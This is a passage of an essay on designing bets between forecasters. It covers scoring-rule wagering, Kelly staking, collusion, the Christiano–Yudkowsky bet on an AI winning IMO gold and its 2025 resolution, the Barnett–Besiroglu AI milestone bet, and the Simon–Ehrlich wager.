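Its main practical weakness is that little money changes hands. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, object that players lose only a tiny part of their wagers even in the worst case, which goes against the spirit of betting. In the two-person example, each player deposits $1,000 but can lose at most $70.40. Players also can't win more than they wagered, whereas a long shot at a racetrack can pay many times the stake. Lambert and colleagues suggest raising the stakes with a coin toss. On heads the operator uses the ordinary score, and on tails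 a crude one that gives full marks to any forecast on the right side of 50%. This doesn't raise the stakes between forecasters at 8% and 16%, because both are below 50% and always get the same crude score. Two people betting privately can more simply make each point worth more. At $10,000 a point, the higher forecaster risks $192 to win $1,408.

### The logarithmic version and Kelly betting

Two forecasters can also settle up by the difference in their logarithmic scores. If the event happens, the 8% forecaster pays the 16% forecaster ln(0.16/0.08) = 0.693 points. If it doesn't, the 16% forecaster pays the 8% forecaster ln(0.92/0.84) = 0.091 points. Both break even on average if the event's true probability is 11.6%, slightly below the 12% midpoint of their forecasts.

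The Brier and logarithmic rules differ in how much weight they give a disagreement. Under the Brier rule, the higher forecaster expects to gain the same amount from 16% against 8% as from 56% against 48%, since both pairs are eight points apart. Under the logarithmic rule, that forecaster expects to gain 0.034 points from the first pair and 0.013 from the second. Giving the first pair more weight seems right, because one forecaster thinks a rare event is twice as likely as the other does. But the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so the rule needs a cap on the penalty or a ban on extreme reports.

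The logarithmic score can be turned into money through Kelly betting, in which a bettor stakes fractions of his wealth to maximise its expected logarithm, which makes his wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simple case. A bettor who thinks an event has a 16% chance is offered even odds on both sides, so he puts 16% of his wealth on the event and 84% against it. The winning stake doubles, leaving him with 0.32 times his original wealth if the event happens and 1.68 times if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is his logarithmic score plus a constant, ln 2, so splitting his wealth according to his true belief maximises both his expected score and the expected logarithm of his wealth.

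At other odds, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability the odds implied for it, as *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) sets out. If the odds imply 8% for the event, the bettor who believes 16% doubles his wealth when it happens and keeps 0.84/0.92, or about 91%, when it doesn't. He can get the same result with a single bet on the event. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) derives the stake as (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of his wealth, where *p* is his probability and *a* is the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. Here that is 0.08/0.92, or 8.7%.

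Two Kelly bettors betting against each other need a price at which one wants to buy exactly as many contracts as the other wants to sell. Under the stake formula, that price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If their probabilities are 16% and 8% and each has $10,000, the price is again 12%, but the bet is far larger than the Brier one. The believer stakes about $455 to win $3,333, so the sceptic risks a third of his wealth. If the event happens, the believer ends with twice as much money as the sceptic. The next time they disagree at 16% and 8%, the price will be 13.3%, closer to the believer's view.

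Kelly stakes are dangerous for someone who overrates his judgement. Suppose the forecaster who believes 16% bets repeatedly at odds that imply 8%, and the true chance is 10%. The odds favour him, but at full Kelly stakes his wealth shrinks in the long run by about 1.2% a bet. At half those stakes, his wealth would stay roughly steady. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that bettors commonly stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason. The case for this is even stronger with AI forecasts, because most questions come up only once and hardly anyone has a long enough record to know how good his judgement is.

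### When the better score takes the whole pot

Paying all the money to the forecaster with the better score gives both a reason to exaggerate, as in a tournament, and the effect is extreme with two people and one question. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

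For the pair at 16% and 8%, the distortion even reverses which forecaster reports the higher probability. If both report honestly, the higher forecaster takes the pot only if the event happens, so he gives himself a 16% chance of winning. Reporting 7% instead would raise that chance to 84%. His opponent can anticipate this and go lower still, and soon both reports are close to zero and neither reflects what the forecaster believes.

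This also happens in larger contests. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of awarding a single prize makes honest reporting strictly the best strategy. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. For many independent questions, they hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

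Chen and colleagues run a similar lottery for a pot of wagers, with tickets in proportion to what each player would have received under weighted-score wagering. If forecasters at 16% and 8% put in $1,000 each and the event happens, the forecaster at 16% gets 53.5% of the tickets for the $2,000. The lottery gives both forecasters a reason to report honestly and puts their full wagers at risk, but the better forecaster's chance of winning is little better than a coin toss. Two people who want the better forecast to win would do better to pay the difference in scores.

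### Collusion

A player acting alone does best by reporting honestly, but players who disagree can do better by coordinating. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that if two or more of them all report the same suitably chosen number, they jointly receive more, whatever the outcome, than if each had reported honestly. Under the Brier score, that number is the wager-weighted average of their beliefs.

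In the three-player example, the players at 8% and 16% could both report 12%. Together they would then lose $284.40 instead of $286.00 if the event happens, and win $75.60 instead of $74.00 if it doesn't. Either way, they gain $1.60 at the third player's expense. The gain is small because the two nearly agree, but it grows with the square of their disagreement. If they had believed 10% and 90%, both reporting 50% would have left them $160 better off together, whatever the outcome.

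Chun and Shachter point out that a middleman could collect this money without the players' knowledge. A website could accept everyone's forecasts, promise to pay each person what their own forecast would have earned, and submit the average in place of each forecast. It would make a sure profit whenever its customers disagreed, even if it knew nothing about the subject.

A single outsider can do something similar. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when others disagree, anyone whose forecast falls within a certain range is guaranteed to profit. If two players have wagered $1,000 each on forecasts of 10% and 90%, a newcomer who wagers $1,000 on 50% makes a profit of $106.67 whether or not the event happens.

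This kind of collusion can't happen in a bet between two people, because colluders need an outsider to take money from. A sceptic who bets with several members of the same forecasting group is more exposed to it, since they can easily compare forecasts before submitting them.

### Risk aversion

The proofs of truthfulness assume that players care only about their expected winnings. Someone who minds losing $1,000 more than he enjoys winning it will move his report toward his opponent's, because that makes the bet smaller.

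Suppose a believer has $10,000 and values money by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor does. He thinks the probability is 16% and knows that his opponent will report 8%. At $1,000 a point, his best report is 15.8%, which is close enough to honest for practical purposes. At $50,000 a point, it is 11.9%, and a reader of the bet would badly misjudge what he thinks. Lambert and colleagues defend their assumption by restricting it to small stakes, and they cite racetrack evidence that it roughly holds when people bet small amounts.

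A lottery for the pot also fixes this distortion. A player can only win or lose, so however cautious he is, he wants the highest chance of winning, and honest reporting gives him that. He may still prefer not to enter, since he would have nearly an even chance of losing his whole wager.

### Learning from the other side

Lambert and colleagues designed their mechanism for players who would not change their minds on hearing what the others think. But a well-informed person's willingness to bet against a forecast is evidence against it. The no-trade theorem in economics implies that perfectly rational people who started from the same assumptions would take this evidence into account until neither wanted to bet. Chen, Liu and Wang reply that real people do "agree to disagree", and that most are closer to fixed beliefs than to perfect updating. This seems true of people who have argued about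 AI timelines in public for years and still want to bet.

Learning can also bias the reports. Lambert and colleagues give an example with three players. The first has no information and gives the event a 50% chance, the second knows the outcome, and the third bets only when his private information indicates that the event won't happen. The pot is therefore larger on average when the event doesn't happen, and the first player's forecast affects her payment more when the pot is larger, so her best report is about 49.4% instead of 50%. The bias is small here and shrinks as the number of players grows, but a bet between two people has too few players to benefit from that.

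Two people can avoid this bias by fixing the value of a point in advance, so that the size of the pot carries no information. They should also exchange their probabilities simultaneously. If one speaks first and the other tends to adjust toward what he hears, the first can profit by giving a misleading number that makes the other's forecast less accurate.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) developed a different solution in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* while trying to combine forecasts from several language models. They point out that under weighted-score wagering, a player who expects to beat the average should wager as much as the rules allow, and one who doesn't should wager nothing. The wager therefore gives almost no indication of how large an advantage he thinks he has.

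They change the payment in two ways. They compare each player's score with the average of the other players' scores, and they charge a fee that rises with the square of his wager. His best wager is then proportional to the advantage he expects. Under the Brier score, a player facing a single opponent would wager about six times as much if he saw a 20-point gap between their forecasts as he would if he saw an eight-point gap. Honest reporting is also best even if players learn from one another. But the payments no longer add up to zero, so a third party has to cover any shortfall, up to a known limit. For two people with a private bet, finding that third party is probably harder than agreeing on the value of a point.

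## Finding a question on which two theories of AI progress differ

Two people whose theories disagree can't bet until they find a question on which their forecasts differ. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, spent months looking for one in late 2021. Christiano had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly, and they ended up with one small bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

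### Gradual or abrupt progress

Christiano expected mostly continuous progress, though he gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction in checkable form: world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be an extraordinary boom, but people would see it coming. Christiano reasons that before anyone can build a remarkable machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still worth a lot, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI should arrive well before AI that is great at it.

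Yudkowsky expected occasional abrupt breaks. He argued that a technology can improve smoothly on some measure while what people can do with it jumps. For example, chimpanzees have most of the brain that humans have, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew, and earlier machines didn't fly at all. He also thought regulation would keep early AI from having much effect on the economy, so world output could grow at its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore the regulators killed everyone.

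Christiano answered some of these examples by saying that abrupt gains came mainly in fields where few people were trying. In his view, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo leapt ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He expected such leaps to become rarer as AI became a huge industry. Yudkowsky replied that even a huge industry can neglect the one line of research that matters.

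The two theories imply very different amounts of warning for people. But as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, the worlds they describe look the same until almost the end.

### Trends that both sides claimed

Yudkowsky and Christiano began discussing bets in an online chat in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had written that people who accept arguments like Christiano's are surprised by systems such as AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. Christiano objected that this was hindsight and that nobody can say it without making some prediction of their own, and he offered to bet about 2025. He later extended the offer to any topic in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose the question.

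Yudkowsky struggled to find a question on which his theory and Christiano's differed. In a later chat with Christiano and Cotra, he explained that he and Christiano each thought their own theory fitted the present world perfectly well. If they were asked where some measure would stand in two years, both would extend the same line on the same graph.

Yudkowsky imagined how an attempt to find a bet might go. He would point out that AI was taking less and less time to get from human level to superhuman level at a task, which seemed to him to favour his own theory. Christiano would happily bet on the trend continuing. Yudkowsky would protest that Christiano's theory did not imply this trend, Christiano would say that he could follow trends like anyone else, and they would have no bet.

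Cotra suggested betting on a basket of trends, or on whether Christiano's forecasts would be as accurate as he expected, but Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on neither. Yudkowsky thought betting would be easier if they could see only the first two points on a graph, such as the values for 2010 and 2011, and had to predict the rest from their theories. But both already knew too much about the field for this to work well.

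Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed news as it arrived. In October, Yudkowsky counted one item as slight evidence for Christiano's view. In November, he thought a report about EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would contradict that view if true. Interpreting news this way is a weaker test than a bet, because each side can decide what a result means after seeing it.

### Broad and narrow predictions

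Yudkowsky thought Christiano's theory should yield narrow predictions, which put most of their probability on a small range of outcomes, while his own yielded broad ones. He wanted to bet against Christiano's narrow predictions without having to say what would happen instead.

They discussed doing this with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might therefore let Christiano name a path and bet on "literally anything else but that".

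Such a bet can be fair. Suppose Christiano gave a 60% chance that revenue would stay within a certain distance of his path, and Yudkowsky gave it 30%. They could bet at a break-even probability of 45%, and Yudkowsky would win if revenue ended up above or below the range.

Christiano doubted that it would work for Codex. A sudden jump in a product's value would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, but a failure to make money would not, so he preferred to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure. A more general problem was that both wanted to use ordinary forecasting based on past data. Yudkowsky wanted to use it against predictions he considered too narrow, but Christiano would make his own range as wide as the data suggested. Yudkowsky thought the theory implied many of these narrow predictions, but Christiano had never made them.

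Christiano replied that anyone who calls a way of reasoning empirically worthless should be able to name a future case where it will go wrong. Christiano could then accept the bet or explain why his method didn't apply. If Yudkowsky couldn't name such a case, the two agreed about everything observable so far, and neither could claim that events were proving him right.

This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's claim that gradualists keep being surprised, but it doesn't show that progress will be gradual. Yudkowsky softened that claim, saying instead that when he tried Christiano's way of reasoning himself, it explained the past badly and he couldn't tell why it implied one thing and not another. He had also said that his more confident predictions were about what happens after AI far outstrips people, so an opponent has very little to bet against before then.

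Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano publish his forecasts for the next five years and take the credit if they came true. Christiano didn't see what that would settle, because if two of 20 unlikely events on his list happened, people would still need a rival's probabilities to judge whether he had done well.

### Events that count for only one side

Yudkowsky proposed that he and Christiano work backwards from the end, each naming events that would make him suspect the other's theory was right. Yudkowsky said he would concede a great victory to Christiano if a company spent $10 trillion on training one model, or if fairly good programmers commonly earned $20 million a year.

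But Christiano's theory didn't predict that either event would happen soon, so we could conclude nothing if neither did. A deadline only partly fixes this. Suppose one theory gives an event a 5% chance by 2030 and the other gives it 1%. If the event happens by then, the odds of the first theory relative to the second increase fivefold. If it doesn't, the odds shift toward the second by only about 4% (0.99/0.95).

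A bet on economic growth had the same problem. Christiano was willing to give a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10%, driven by automation, before 2045. Yudkowsky would have little use for the winnings if he won before 2045, because he could hardly win that early unless the world was about to end.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event that would support Yudkowsky's view and considered a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that this would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might say more than 90%. Yudkowsky said about 65% if powerful AI was a long way off and 40% if it came within five years, because people might not get round to that particular problem. The five-year figure was only about seven points from Christiano's.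 Christiano added that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much.

The most promising question was how much computing power a single new idea can save. Christiano expected that within a few years, a single innovation that helped as much as spending four times more on computing would greatly surprise him. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the one from the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Christiano checked the original transformer paper and found savings of roughly tenfold on English–French translation and a hundredfold on English–German. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view. He also agreed that it would be significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory on translation the next year with a tenth of the computing power.

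This disagreement was close to the centre of the dispute but hard to turn into a bet. The two sides would have had to agree on which fields were crowded enough to count and which older system to use for comparison. Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would publish the necessary figures for their expensive models.

### The Olympiad bet

The bet they did make came out of an online discussion in November 2021. Yudkowsky suspected that computer theorem-proving lacked an important idea and could advance quickly once someone found it. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised at all if an AI won gold in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems over two days. Christiano put the chance at about 1% for 2024 and below 4% by the end of 2025.

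A reader mentioned that the Metaculus crowd gave about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky answered that he was at 16% or more, but would have to look into it before saying how much more. Christiano looked into it and found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and that computers could solve some types of problem almost mechanically. He raised his own figure to 8% and kept 4% for the harder test of solving the contest's most difficult problem. This halved the ratio between Yudkowsky's figure and his.

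Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, reproduces the wording. A system built before the contest had to be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. They modelled the bet on an existing challenge that also required developers to release the system as open source. Yudkowsky refused that condition because he was forecasting what AI could do rather than what a company would choose to release.

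### Credit in bits

They staked no money, only credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster who gains one bit on a rival doubles his weight relative to that rival. The number of bits is the difference between their logarithmic scores, with logarithms taken to base 2:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about 1/8 of a bit.

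By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano in the first case, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky in the second. This assumes that each number is what the theory behind it predicts.

Christiano stood to gain little because he would win whenever nothing unusual happened. He would have needed about eight such wins to make up for one loss.

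The forecast of "at least 16%" was also ambiguous, since Yudkowsky could later claim to have meant more. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance. At one in three, for instance, Yudkowsky could have gained about two bits or lost nearly half a bit. After emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

One commenter objected that doubling anyone's weight over this was far too much. Neither man had spent much effort on the question, so the commenter would multiply the winner's weight by about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and about 1.005 if Christiano did. He would also want to know the details, since a gold medal in 2022 would be more impressive than one in 2025.

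A simple calculation shows why he could be right. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 10% chance that the figures of 16% and 8% reflect the two theories, and a 90% chance that both theories imply about 12% and the difference is noise. The reader should then expect a gold medal with probability 12.4% if Yudkowsky's theory is right and 11.6% if Christiano's is. A gold medal would multiply Yudkowsky's relative weight by 1.07, and no gold medal would multiply Christiano's by 1.01. Christiano largely accepted the objection. He still liked the rule in general, but he moved the claim about doubling to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

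### What happened in July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's description of the test, in which the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. The model received 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold.

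Google DeepMind announced its own result two days later. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) reports that Google's system also scored 35 and failed only on problem 6. Unlike OpenAI's result, Google's was officially recognized.

The results appear to meet the written conditions. OpenAI said it kept to the contest's time limits, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, which left hardly any time to build a new system around the published problems. Neither company had made its system generally available, but the bet didn't require that. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO, so Yudkowsky would probably have lost if he had accepted the open-source condition.

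Yudkowsky won the bet on its written terms, but it is less clear whether either man formally settled it. Christiano had said beforehand that he would judge it on the 2025 contest alone. The Manifold market on the bet was to resolve YES if he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The market's page lists it as resolved on 9 December but includes no such acknowledgement.

### What the result says about the dispute

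Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won gold in some years but not all, and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would move toward Yudkowsky's view, but less than if it had done better. The 2025 result was much like this, since both systems missed problem 6, the hardest that year.

The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, Christiano might have won even though AI was just as capable. He had worried about this kind of luck when he raised his forecast to 8%.

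There were also earlier signs that an AI might win gold. Google DeepMind had reached silver standard in 2024, though *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* notes that its system had exceeded the time limits. Months before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold at one point put the chance of gold at 85%. This looks more like steady progress, if faster than Christiano expected, than an abrupt break. Yudkowsky can reply that the new reasoning models were the missing idea he had been waiting for. The bet's terms covered only whether an AI would win gold, so its result can't show which account is right.

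Yudkowsky also won even though he had given gold only a 16% chance. His Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. In 2022, one commenter had said he would take Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would go well above 16%. If those higher forecasts did well, that would be evidence that AI mathematics was advancing quickly, which someone can believe without expecting sudden breaks.

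Astral Codex Ten had suggested updating "a little towards Eliezer" if an AI won, but admitted to not having followed how the Olympiad connected to the rest of the argument. A small update seems about right, because the two men had replaced a question close to their dispute (how much one new idea can save) with one that outsiders could judge.

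## Betting on how many of a set of forecasts will come true

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent months looking for one question on which their theories would give different predictions. A sceptic who distrusts a whole class of forecasts can skip that search and bet on how many of them will come true. The forecaster's probabilities determine the odds, and the sceptic only has to say whether he expects fewer or more forecasts to come true than those probabilities imply.

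### The expected count

Suppose a forecaster gives each of six AI milestones a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028. He should expect 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 of them to happen. For any set of forecasts, the expected count is the sum of the probabilities,

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

This holds even if the probabilities differ or one milestone makes another more likely.

To turn this into a bet, the forecaster pays the sceptic $180 at the start, and the sceptic pays him $100 for every milestone that happens. The sceptic gains $180 if none happens and $80 if one does, but he loses $20 if two happen and $420 if all six do. By the forecaster's own numbers, these gains and losses average out to zero, so he can't call the price unfair without giving up at least one of his forecasts. The sceptic doesn't need probabilities of his own or to know which forecasts are wrong, as long as he thinks they are too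 high overall. If he thinks they are too low, he can take the other side at the same price.

A forecaster who expects to break even has little reason to bet, so the sceptic may have to accept a bit less, say $170. The forecaster then expects to gain $10.

In the 2025 survey, the median probabilities that OpenAI would raise each of its three risk ratings add up to 1.55. A sceptic who took $155 and promised to pay $100 for each rating raised would have lost $145, because OpenAI raised all three.

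### Why correlation changes the odds

Many people prefer a bet with one winner and a fixed stake, such as a bet that at most one of the six milestones will happen. (Marcus and Brundage's bet also depends on a count of tasks.) The price of this kind of bet depends on how the milestones are linked. If they are independent, the chance of at most one is

0.7⁶ + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.118 + 0.303 = 42%.

If six milestones each have a 30% chance, and either all of them happen or none do, the chance of at most one happening is 70%. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. For example, the forecaster may think that progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each milestone a 50% chance, or slow, giving each a 10% chance.

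| Link between the six milestones | Expected count | Chance of at most one | Sceptic's fair stake against $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.8 | 42% | $72 |
| Fast or slow progress, equally likely | 1.8 | 50% | $99 |
| All happen or none does | 1.8 | 70% | $233 |

At even odds, a forecaster who thinks the milestones are independent should bet that two or more will happen, because he gives this a 58% chance. If he thinks that either all of them will happen or none will, he gives it only a 30% chance and would expect to lose $40 on a $100 bet, even though his probability for each milestone is the same in both cases. The effect reverses at a higher threshold, where the chance of four or more is 7% if the milestones are independent and 30% if they all happen or none do.

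The two sides therefore have to agree on how correlated the outcomes are before they can set the odds. Six forecasts of 30% are consistent with any chance from 10% to 84% that at most one comes true, so a sceptic can't work out fair odds from them alone. The simplest solution is to ask the forecaster for his probability of "at most one" as well and set the odds from that, so that the sceptic still doesn't need a probability of his own.

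Paying $100 per milestone avoids the problem, since $180 is the right price however the milestones are correlated. But correlation still affects the risk. By the forecaster's probabilities, the sceptic has less than one chance in 1,000 of losing the full $420 if the milestones are independent, and a 30% chance if they either all come true or all fail.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu offer

In April 2022, a LessWrong post claimed a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. AI progress researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In their reply, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would occur. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030.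 The longer bet could be split into repeated two-year contracts.

Barnett later went through the list and found fault with almost every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
| --- | --- |
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | Random guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| One training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would easily be enough |
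| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes at close to human speed | Still a good bet for the sceptics |
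| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Tomás B. accepted the 2026 bet at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500. To expect a profit, Helm-Burger had to believe there was more than a 75% chance that at least two milestones would be met.

Commenters objected that these odds did not contradict the original claim. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance should give easier milestones a higher chance, but not necessarily 50% by 2026 or 75% by 2030. Barnett answered that anyone who thought human-level AI might be close should find the milestones very likely, because they fell far short of it. Others replied that an AI could take over the world without being able to drive or wash dishes. The original post had given no probabilities for any such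 list, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to guess what its author was committed to. They could have found out whether they had a bet by asking him for his probability that at most one of the milestones would be met.

The list was also riskier for them than it looks, because two of seven milestones can easily happen even if each one is unlikely. Someone who gives each milestone an independent 25% chance should expect at most one to happen only 44% of the time, and so should turn down the even bet.

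Barnett expected from the start to lose the 2030 bet, but offering it still made sense because at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. In mid-2022, a Google model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. He downloaded the problems, read them and found many surprisingly easy. The old record had also come from GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He now put his chances of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which were his break-even probabilities. When a commenter offered him a second bet that replaced MATH with something else, he declined, saying he had been too careless the first time.

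By November Barnett thought he would probably lose. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026*, he said that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't noticed that past trends implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. When Barnett conceded, it wasn't clear that AI had reached any of the milestones. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, for instance, but the terms required more than 80% on each of the test's 57 subjects. Manifold traders seem to have agreed with his judgement, since in early 2025 they put the sceptics' chance of winning the 2026 version at 8%. The Olympiad results that July appear to have met one of the milestones.

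One reader thought Barnett should now accept the original claim and expect human-level AI between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett disagreed. He and Besiroglu had explained that they chose benchmarks because people with very different theories could all expect AI to do well on them first. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically changes human life was still 2047, down from about 2070, because of possible delays such as war and regulation. So although the bet was a fair test of his views on benchmarks, it was a poor test of the views that had led him to offer it. He might have avoided this by including some economic milestones, although these would have suited fewer opponents.

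### Cotra's basket of trends

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky make a count bet on a basket of trends. They would take *N* measures of AI performance that had each improved predictably as models grew, and bet on whether more than *K* of them would break upward within two or three years. Christiano trusted such trends and Yudkowsky expected new ideas to disrupt them, so Cotra was puzzled that Yudkowsky hadn't eagerly accepted. She offered to find someone to compile the list.

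Christiano and colleagues record two objections from Yudkowsky. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break" and what probabilities they would assign. Depending on the margin allowed around the trend line, almost any result or almost none could count as a break. He also expected them both to forecast from past data and end up agreeing, as with single trends.

The forecaster can at least define what counts as a break. Suppose Christiano set a range for each of 20 measures, with a 5% chance of the result landing above it, and counted each result above its range as a break. He would expect one break on average. If the measures were independent, he should give four or more breaks a 1.6% chance. If either all of them broke or none did, that chance would be 5%.

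Yudkowsky expected trends to break upward when someone invented an algorithm as important as the transformer, and such an invention could lift many measures at once. He and Christiano might have agreed on how often a typical trend breaks but disagreed on how often several break together. A bet on a high count would have tested that difference, which no bet on a single trend can do. Yudkowsky said that their disagreement was easier to see across a whole portfolio of benchmarks, but he still doubted that they could agree on terms.

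His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that developers have a reason to work on any benchmark used to measure progress, so scores can keep rising on schedule after they have stopped reflecting real ability. Yudkowsky was therefore more confident that a trend would continue if a benchmark could measure it, even though he expected surprises in what AI could really do. He thought people's own sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. Adding more benchmarks to the list doesn't help, because developers have the same incentive on every one and the distortions don't cancel out. The risk is greatest for a sceptic who bets on a low count, since he can lose the bet even if the systems are good at little besides the tests.

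### Open offers and the Simon–Ehrlich wager

In an open offer, one side states only a direction and lets the other pick the items. Christiano's offer to Yudkowsky was much like this, but the best-known example is about metals. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would prevent this. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) quotes Simon's offer to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments "will not rise in the long run".

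Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting in September 1980. They put $200 on each metal, for a total of $1,000. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the increase, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon the decrease. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats this as a short sale by Simon of a portfolio that Ehrlich had picked. Simon took the larger risk, as the seller does in any short sale, because his possible loss was unlimited, while Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000 since prices can't fall below zero.

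All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60% and copper by about 20%, but nickel and chromium had fallen only slightly. If the bet had counted how many metals fell in price, Simon would have won five to nil in 1990. A year earlier, nickel and chromium were still above their 1980 prices, and he would have won three to two. A count is easier to understand than a payment based on the total change, but it treats a tiny fall the same as a large one.

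Researchers still dispute how much the result depended on the choice of decade. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. For him, 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst periods, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. They conclude that Simon was lucky. But the periods overlap so heavily that they contain only about as much information as 11 separate decades, and winning 60% of 11 fairly even bets would not be surprising. Our World in Data instead scored each metal separately over calendar decades since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time.

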